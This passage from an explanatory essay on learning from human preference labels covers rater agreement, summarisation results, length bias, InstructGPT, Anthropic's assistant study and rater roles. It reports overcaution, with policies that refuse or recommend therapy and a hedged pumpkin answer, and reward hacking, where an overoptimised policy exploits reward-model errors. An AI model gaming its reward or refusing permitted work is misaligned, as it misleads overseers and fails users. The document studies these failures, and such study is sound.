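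When comparing two summaries by the same small model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, with margins of 2 and 4 percentage points respectively. So trained raters matched a researcher's pick about as often as another researcher did. Given the margins, the difference is too small to show that raters applied the researchers' standard better than the researchers themselves. Over the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. Taking the majority of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77% on the comparisons where the team could test this.

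When researchers discussed a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. Politeness may explain some of that agreement, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from details one person had missed or weighed differently, and less of it from incompatible ideas of a good summary.

The team mostly collected one label per comparison, preferring more comparisons to more reliable ones. Dropping low-confidence labels or the less reliable workers generally made the reward model less accurate. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found something similar when they re-used the published comparisons. Agreement ranged from an 11 to 11 split among 22 raters on one pair to a unanimous choice by all 22 on another. They trained reward models on sets of 2,000 pairs with different levels of agreement. The set with the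 least agreement produced clearly the worst model, but a set covering the full range produced a better model than the most unanimous pairs did, probably because easy pairs teach a reward model only the obvious differences.

### What the trained summarisers achieved

Stiennon and colleagues worked with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by its poster. They chose Reddit over news partly because copying an article's first sentences does very well on news. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries written by the posters, by models that imitated the posters, and by successive policies trained on earlier labels.

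Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, fine-tuned only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. That model had learned to write like the posters, including the careless ones. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did even better than the smaller policy. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality and gave a 7 to 45% of this policy's summaries, 23% of the posters' and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size.

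Hired raters also made these judgments, but this time the researchers had checked them. On the comparisons behind the main result, raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with each other. The larger policy did not win by copying more of the post, since it took 46% of its pairs of adjacent words from the post, while the imitation model took 49%.

The two groups of raters also differed on summaries copied from the start of a post. In the 2019 study, raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but in the later study such extracts from Reddit posts did poorly. The data weren't identical, since Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out many weak reference summaries. Even so, I think this reversal is the best evidence in the two papers that training the raters changed what the labels meant.

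The 61% and 43% figures don't fairly compare learning from comparisons with learning from demonstrations. The raters put in thousands of hours, while the imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent as much labour on high-quality demonstrations, which was beyond their budget. Their result shows that comparisons beat quickly written demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether a skilled writer's time is better spent comparing summaries or writing them.

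### Length

Within the 48-token limit, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write them. To estimate the effect of length, the team fitted a statistical model that predicts the rater's choice from which policy wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, the model predicts the result for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the larger policy's win rate against the posters' summaries by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the policy's lead over the imitation model of the same size.

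This preference wasn't obviously a mistake. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and there is no fixed rule for how much added coverage justifies an extra line. Conciseness came fifth of the six qualities in the instructions.

The reward model, however, had a bias towards length that the raters didn't share. The team asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then measured how often other raters and the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made a summary longer, raters and the larger reward model both chose the improved version 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, raters still chose it 76% of the time, but the reward model only 66%.

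### Transfer to news

The policies had learned only from Reddit, but they also summarised news articles well. On the 7-point scale, the larger policy averaged 5.25 with summaries of about 175 characters. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.40 and used about 300 characters. An imitation model trained only on Reddit scored 4.41. Training on raters' comparisons of post summaries evidently improved summaries of other kinds of text too.

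On news, even these carefully trained raters scored an article's first three sentences higher than the human reference summary, 6.23 to 5.54. The first three sentences were about 50% longer, which explained much of the gap but not all of it. The researchers looked at 143 of these judgements and found 20 in which the raters had put the first three sentences ahead by 3 points or more. The raters were right, because the references were often poor summaries. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were the bullet-point highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline.

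This makes the 2019 result look a little less damning. At least for news, the raters' preference for copied sentences may partly have reflected sound judgement that the references were bad. Researchers had to read the articles themselves to find this out.

### ROUGE and learned rewards

Before reward models, researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human reference. ROUGE takes little computation and needs no raters. But it can underrate a good summary that uses different words from the reference, or overrate a bad one that uses the same words to make a false claim.

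ROUGE matched the rater's choice on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the imitation models, but did no better than chance on pairs from the trained policy. It therefore failed as the summaries got better, when developers most need to tell them apart. The larger reward model matched raters on 62% of the trained policy's pairs, about the rate at which raters matched each other.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising each measure. They used best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one, with $n$ up to 2,048. Summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those selected by a reward model, and at a much lower quality.

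### Overoptimisation

A reward model also stops being useful if a policy optimises it hard enough. To see where that happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own. With a strong penalty, the policy stayed close to the starting model and its summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the preference predicted by the reward model kept rising, but the raters' actual preference fell behind and then dropped, until the two were negatively correlated.

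The most extreme policy reached a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final policies. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wants to learn gymnastics began: "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its other summaries followed the same template, with "stubbornly" near the start and often "pls halp" at the end. They still gave the rough gist of each post, but they were unpleasant to read.

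A KL divergence of 250 means that a typical output of this policy was around $e^{250}$, or $10^{108}$, times less likely under the starting model. No rater had compared texts like these, so the reward model had to extrapolate from ordinary summaries, which can go wrong. In one probe, the team added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, although the posters weren't asking for advice. Most of the training posts came from relationship forums, where people usually ask for advice and good summaries include the request. I suspect that "pls halp" raises the score for the same reason.

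This failure differs from the copying in 2019, although in both cases the reward rose and the summaries were not what the researchers wanted. Raters disliked the gymnastics summary as soon as they saw it, so the reward model had mispredicted their preferences. In 2019, the reward model correctly predicted that raters would like the copied sentences. Developers can show the policy's outputs to the raters to find out which failure they have. If the raters object, the reward model is wrong. If they approve, the outputs may be good or the raters may be wrong, and someone has to check more carefully than the raters did.

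More labels help with the first failure. Stiennon and colleagues trained their last reward model on more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries written by policies trained to maximise the previous model's reward, so raters could mark down those policies' recurring faults. More labels from the 2019 raters would only have reinforced the reward for copying, so the researchers had to change the instructions, the training or the raters.

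### How overoptimisation grows

Measuring this effect in detail with people would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They could then optimise a small model's score and check the gold score at every step.

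Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ sampling and for reinforcement learning. The constant $a$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, where it equals $a^2/4b$. If $a$ stays the same, halving $b$ lets the policy move twice as far before quality declines and doubles the best score it can reach. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on samples of up to 1,000 and then tested it with $n$ up to 60,000, where it still held.

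Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the curve was less clean. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did barely better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more.

The downturn also shows what kind of error is involved. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent random noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with score $s$, the average true quality is then

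$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in score is real and half is luck. Noise of this kind makes the gains from optimisation smaller, but a higher score never means lower quality on average. Since the gold score did fall, the reward models must have made errors of another kind. Gao and colleagues mainly blame features such as length, which correlate with quality in the training data but stop doing so once a policy pushes them further.

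Their formula also supports collecting labels in batches. Suppose a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model trained on fresh labels at each stage, and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout. Each stage adds $(d/k)\,(a - b\log(d/k))$, and the total is

$$d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

which is $b\,d\log k$ more than a single stage would give. This is a calculation from the fitted curve, and Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment.

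They were less encouraging about the KL penalty. In their runs, a policy trained with the penalty had the same gold score as one trained without it at the same distance from the starting model. The penalty worked like stopping training early, which also limits how far the policy moves, though they warn that this could depend on their settings.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, used GPT-4 to judge quality, and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted them well. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it didn't stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models that had to stay closer to their starting point, relied more on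 length.

More recent work asks how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. The reason for the logarithm is that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ outputs, and training can do no better than learn which of these is best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of $m$ random outputs lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly. Multiplying 65,000 comparisons by ten would raise this limit by only about 10%. The formula also implies that the KL allowance should grow with $\log M$. A smaller allowance wastes information in the labels, and a larger one invites overoptimisation.

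Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and report that the formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true measure of quality, so neither experiment can include a rater who is fooled. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give OpenAI's grasping robot as an example of what it leaves out.

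### Why summaries were a favourable case

Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts of at most 512 tokens, which a person can read in a minute or two. The post contains everything needed to judge the summary, so raters can look up any claim they doubt, and researchers can check the raters' judgments the same way. The team wrote that to notice that a summary of an article is wrong, "one simply has to read the original article". A bad summary also does little harm.

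Even so, judging summaries well took training. Gooding and Mansoor cite earlier studies in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries didn't correlate with those of experts. Some cases remained hard even after training. In one post, a woman planning her wedding fears that she will cry while trying on dresses, because her mother left when she was 14, and that her crying will offend her future mother-in-law. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other mentions only that she might cry and cause offence, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one.

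Raters and researchers could at least argue about such a case with the post in front of them. People also had little reason to object to the researchers' standard, since they broadly agree on what a summary is for. Stiennon and colleagues expected less agreement on more complex tasks, where people disagree about how a model should behave. They thought researchers' labels would probably be the wrong standard for those tasks, and that the groups affected by a model should help define what counts as good and take part in the rating.

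In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", the researchers said the problem they most wanted to work on next was tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. One approach they suggested was to train models that help people judge quickly and accurately, and OpenAI later tried this on summaries of whole books. Their quality control would be of little use on such tasks, because it compared raters' judgments with those of researchers who had read the post and could see for themselves which summary was better. If the researchers can't tell either, high agreement may only mean that the same output has fooled everyone.

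## InstructGPT: ranking answers to other people's instructions

Everyone who rated Reddit summaries did the same task, and the researchers who set it could describe a good summary. OpenAI then applied the method to whatever its customers typed. One customer might want a story about a bear at the beach, another a list of science fiction books, another a sarcastic chatbot. The rater who ranks the answers didn't write the prompt and can't ask the customer what they meant.

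Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with up to 175 billion parameters trained to predict the next word of internet text. Such a model often continues the text of an instruction instead of carrying it out. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. The team wanted models that do what users intend, including what they rarely spell out, such as that the answer should be true. They called the trained models InstructGPT.

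### Where the prompts came from

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts, and the team looked for at least 75% agreement with its own flags and rankings. The contractors then wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and did most of the final evaluation.

Most prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out early versions of InstructGPT. But the contractors wrote the first prompts themselves, because those early versions needed training data before anyone could use them, and customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions.

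| Training stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What the raters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote 89% of the prompts used for demonstrations, so when they wrote demonstrations they mostly worked on tasks that they or their colleagues had invented. Customers wrote 80% of the prompts in the ranking data, so contractors had to guess what a stranger wanted mainly when they ranked answers.

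The tasks also varied much more than they had two years earlier, when the only task was summarization. About 46% of the prompts in the ranking data asked the model to generate some text, 12% asked an open question, 11% asked for ideas and 4% asked for a summary.

### From a ranking to pairs

Reading and understanding a prompt takes time, so the team had raters rank several answers to it at once. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, or 6 for four answers and 36 for nine.

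The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 separate judgements, because the eight pairs of neighbours determine the other 28. A ranking also can't record a circular preference, since the rater has to put the answers in order. Raters could mark ties, but the team dropped them from the training data.

At first the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent. Each of nine answers then appeared in eight separate training updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. For one ranking, the loss is the average of the usual Bradley–Terry loss over its pairs:

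$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Dividing by the number of pairs gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four. Processing all of a prompt's pairs together also takes less computation, because the reward model processes each answer once instead of once per pair. The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, since training one with 175 billion could be unstable. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the team shifted them to give the contractors' demonstrations an average score of zero.

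### What the pretraining data repaired

In the last stage, the policy answered customers' prompts and received the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. Raters liked the results, but the policy got worse at several standard tests. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text, known as pretraining data, repaired much of the damage. These are scores for the largest models, without worked examples in the prompt:

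| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need some arithmetic or sorting) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The repair adds a term to the quantity that training maximises:

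$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

The new term raises the probability that the policy gives to ordinary text, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. On the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty instead didn't remove the losses, even with $\beta$ at 100 times its usual value, and it sharply reduced the reward. The losses likely remained because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve skills that those prompts rarely use.

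Raters would not have found this problem. Their preferences hardly changed when the team added the pretraining data, because the raters judged answers to customers' prompts, while the damage showed up on other tasks.

### What the rankings achieved

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples of instructions being followed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

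Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The researchers who assembled the collections had not seen customers' prompts. They mostly included classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically but made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

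The training also carried over to requests raters had hardly covered. More than 96% of the data was in English, and the team generally told raters to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. Yet InstructGPT wrote a French story about a frog. When asked what a list does in a short program, it explained that the list stores binomial coefficients, while GPT-3 responded with multiple-choice options. These examples suggest that the model had learned something general about following instructions.

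The team chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often it occurred, so it is hard to say how general it is. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Its explanation of the program also wasn't quite correct, which a rater who can't read code would have missed.

The team hired a second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, to test whether the model had learned only the tastes of the original 40. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. Reward models were also almost as accurate at predicting the choices of raters they hadn't trained on (69.6%) as those of raters they had (72.4%). But the new raters came from the same vendors and, like the original ones, were reading other people's prompts, so their agreement doesn't show that the people who wrote the prompts would have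 agreed.

### Hedging about a pumpkin

When the team asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that no one can accurately predict it. It listed factors such as the density of the ball and the material of the pumpkin, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came partly from their instruction to raters to reward answers that were humble about what can be known. Raters may have favoured hedged answers as a result, which taught the reward model to score them highly.

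GPT-3's answer was that the ball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets. A sensible rater would prefer InstructGPT's hedged answer to that, so InstructGPT can win the comparison with a poor answer. If raters did overvalue hedging, the 85% win rate wouldn't show it, because raters with the same habit would have counted each needless caveat in InstructGPT's favour.

In another test, the team asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT accepted the premise and reported that some experts believe it helps the brain leave its altered state. The team attributes this to how few training prompts contained false premises. But the answer also resembles the pumpkin answer, since it opens by saying there is no clear answer and then lists theories. By the final evaluations, the researchers had written a rule for such cases. If a prompt asks why Hillary Clinton went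 to jail, for example, the model should reject the premise rather than say the matter is unclear. Raters can apply such a rule easily, but only after someone has noticed that they need it.

### Guessing what the user wanted

The researchers asked raters to do their best to infer what the user meant, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Raters marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. This figure counts only the cases in which the rater noticed a problem, since a label from a rater who confidently misread the prompt looks like any other.

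Many prompts gave raters little information about what the user wanted. Half of those in the ranking data were no longer than 64 tokens, and a quarter were no longer than 20. In one example, which the team wrote to resemble real prompts, a user asks for ten science fiction books to read next. Someone who has read the classics wants a different list from a newcomer, but the rater can't tell from the prompt which one the user is. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who sees only the prompt may misjudge what the user intended.

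Raters also lacked information about how people would use the answers. For a while the team asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation. A toxic comment is harmful from a customer service chatbot but useful to someone building a filter for toxic comments. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contains violence or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

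Even if raters guessed exactly what a customer wanted, the answers might not serve the people who read them. Many customers were building products for others, and Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to keep people on its platform as long as possible, which may not be what those people want. The customers also weren't representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards people in the employees' networks.

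The researchers' preferences also influenced the rankings, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. While collecting training data, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, which they said was what they really cared about. They had avoided this order in training because it would have meant teaching the model when to refuse, and the right refusals depend on where a customer uses the model.

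The reward model therefore learned to predict a different kind of preference from the one the evaluation measured. This makes the 85% somewhat more impressive, since the model won under a standard it hadn't trained on. The mismatch also left InstructGPT usually doing what it was told even when that could cause harm. When asked to be as biased and offensive as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

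### What 73% agreement can hide

The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The second group, who hadn't taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates high for such a complex task. The rates are also close to the 73% agreement among researchers about summaries.

The average agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs of answers. If a share $p$ of all raters favours one answer in a pair, two raters picked at random agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 73% could therefore mean that every pair splits raters about 84 to 16, or that raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%. Most labels reflect a broad consensus in the first case, but in the second, more than half depend on which rater got the prompt.

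To tell these apart, the team would have needed several people to label the same comparisons, but most comparisons had only one labeler. They call this a weakness, because repeated labels could have shown where no single model would satisfy everyone.

In an anonymous survey, all 19 raters who responded agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do. Unclear instructions remain a possible explanation, because people can each be sure what a task means and still understand it differently.

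### Letting the raters write the prompts

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Anthropic had raters judge replies to their own requests, so they didn't have to guess a stranger's intent. Crowdworkers asked a model with 52 billion parameters for help with any text task they liked. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there.

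The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They selected people for the quality of their writing, guessing that good writers would also judge well, whereas OpenAI had selected people for agreement with its own labels. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset. But when they picked out the most prolific workers to evaluate, about 20 people accounted for some 80% of the data.

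Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The figure had been 77% for trained raters of summaries. In some of the disagreements, the researchers may have been the ones who misread what the user wanted, because they were judging replies in someone else's conversation.

Crowdworkers knew what they had asked for, but not necessarily whether the reply was true. The team told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test it scored a fluent explanation of US presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an admission that the assistant didn't know. Researchers had written both replies by hand, and the reward model had been trained only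 on text written by models, which may be why it failed so badly. Still, its most confident mistakes on that test were all of this kind.

For harmlessness, the crowdworkers instead tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two replies. This was good for exploring how badly the model could behave, but because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, later turns contained almost no examples of handling a harmful request well.

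Policies trained on these labels learned to refuse, which was an easy way to score well. Some early ones recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team wanted a model that would explain what was wrong with a request and try to talk the person out of it, but more labels of the same kind couldn't have taught that. They partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future. Anthropic's next project, *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human comparisons for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness.

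### What is the rater's judgement for?

OpenAI treated a rater's disagreement with its researchers as a reason not to hire her, and Anthropic mostly didn't. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers give raters different roles, usually without saying so. Developers may want raters to *extend* the developers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, or to provide *evidence* about something they don't know, either a plain fact or what a community thinks. Or they may give raters the *authority* to decide how the system should behave.

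Each role requires the rater to know something different:

| Role | What the rater must know | Whom to choose | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developers would pick | People who agree with the developers | Someone has misjudged the developers' view |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact, or how to check it | People with the relevant expertise | Someone is wrong |
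| Evidence about a community | The community's view, or just her own if the sample is representative | A representative sample, or good judges of opinion | Part of what the developers want to measure |
| Authority | Her own view, and what her decision will change | A randomly chosen, representative group | A dispute that needs a fair rule |

Authority is the least familiar of these. When raters supply evidence, their judgement counts because it is likely to be right, whereas when they have authority it counts because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote binds people who think it is mistaken. Coyne argues that raters could have authority even over the developers they work for, since governments set up independent agencies and then keep out of their decisions. But a lone contractor has no such authority. The raters must represent the public, and the developers must agree to be bound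 by their decisions. Neither OpenAI's 40 screened contractors nor Anthropic's 20 busiest crowdworkers come close to meeting these conditions.

Coyne classes the Anthropic study as evidence and InstructGPT as extension, since InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The InstructGPT case is more complicated, because the researchers also said they wanted the model to do what the user intended. Coyne allows for this possibility, saying that developers who want to track an outside standard should choose raters who are good at tracking it.

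The right ranking depends on what the user wanted, so the natural way to test raters is to check whether users agree with them. The team instead checked whether raters agreed with researchers, who hadn't written the prompts either. The researchers may have understood their customers better than new contractors did, but they report no check of that. Asking even a few hundred customers to rank the answers to their own prompts would have shown how often raters guessed right.

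Mixing the roles can also spoil the labels. The evaluation instructions for InstructGPT called for outputs that are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater can't tell whether this means the company's idea of harm, her own or the public's, and that this confusion may partly explain low agreement. The criticism is a little unfair, because the instructions defined each word and gave examples. But examples can't cover every prompt, and for the rest a rater still has to choose whose standard to apply.

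Coyne recommends having different people answer different types of question. Developers can decide the model's tone themselves and have raters follow it. People with medical knowledge would judge whether a stated dose is correct, and a sample of the community would judge whether a word is offensive. A representative group with the power to decide would settle whether the model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. This would cost more than a single pool of raters, and someone would still have to weigh the answers against each other when, for example, the most accurate reply is also offensive. Coyne points out that a single reward model already makes such trade-offs without anyone having chosen them.

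### What developers can do about disagreement

Collecting more labels per comparison helps when raters disagree because some of them made unrelated mistakes, but when they disagree because they want different things, following the majority means ignoring what the others want.

Suppose 60% of users want a straight answer about the pumpkin and 40% want every caveat, and the raters split the same way. Training on a single reward model exaggerates the split, as it did with the beach summaries. If both answers start out equally likely, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ favours the straight one by about 58 to 1, and at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 the best policy's odds would be far more extreme. The 40% would almost never get the answer they wanted, even though the reward model predicted the raters' choices perfectly.

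Developers can instead give some raters more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggest doing so for members of a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. *Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 and Coyne discusses, models each rater separately. It leaves the developer to choose explicitly which people or groups determine a verdict and in what proportions, as if picking a jury. Gordon and colleagues used it on toxic comments, where they argued that no classifier can make every user happy.

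Another approach, from Ramesh and colleagues (2024), protects whichever group the model serves worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that supplies 10% of the comparisons gets 10% of the weight. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the loss of policy $\pi$ on the comparisons of group $g$, and $w_g$ is that group's share of the data, the two aims are

$$\min_\pi \sum_g w_g\, L_g(\pi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi)$$

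The second aim stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but everyone still gets the same model. In the pumpkin example it would produce a compromise between the two kinds of answer, which might please nobody. It can also give a lot of influence to a group whose labels are careless, because careless labels are hard to fit and keep that group's loss high.

Developers can avoid the compromise by fitting separate reward models, one for each group or even each person. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same except that the score now depends on the user $u$:

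$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)\big)$$

With separate reward models for people who like caveats and people who don't, each group can get the answers it prefers. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest models that take a group's preferences as an input or that a group can adapt for itself.

Few users will ever make enough comparisons to train a personal reward model on their own. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Developers therefore have to use other people's comparisons as well, and use the individual's own to determine whom she resembles. This still involves guessing a stranger's intent, although with more evidence than one short prompt.

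Separate reward models work well for disagreements about tone or length, where an answer mostly concerns the person who asked for it. But Ouyang and colleagues warn that a model built for one group may still affect everyone else, for example if the group wants convincing propaganda. And if a user prefers replies with web addresses because she never clicks on them and finds that they don't work, training on her reward model will give her more broken addresses. Developers have to know whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because some of them are mistaken, and they can't work that out from one label per comparison. Building a personal reward model also means assuming that the same person would make the same choice if asked again.

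## Whether raters hold the preference that a label records

A Bradley–Terry fit treats each label as a noisy measurement of a fixed preference. It allows for rater error but assumes that the rater has a preference. Developers could check this by asking the same person the same question again, though they rarely do.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes such a test–retest check. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, so they didn't have to guess a stranger's intent. Only one answer used personal details about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, that difference could be due to chance. Some of the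 changes may have been to "about the same", another option on the scale.

If people were equally consistent on every pair, 68% agreement with themselves would mean that a single label matches a person's usual choice four times in five, so it would still be informative. But InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. If people disagree with themselves nearly as often as with others, much of the disagreement between raters may not come from different tastes. A personal reward model would then partly fit choices that the person might not make again.

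Raters are more consistent in other judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, every new rating was within one point of the old one. This suggests that instability depends on the question, although one point is a wide margin on that scale and people were rating similarity rather than preference.

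### Choice blindness

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently explained a choice they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the same method to preference labelling.

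Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses from the dataset that Bai and colleagues published. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of those ten cases, Wu had swapped in the response the person rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

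The written reasons make the 91% less dramatic. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reason described the response the person had chosen, although the other one was on the screen. In 71 it was too vague to match to either. In only 42 cases, or 21%, did it describe the substitute, which clearly shows the person defending the answer they had rejected. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the participant said so in the reason, but nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

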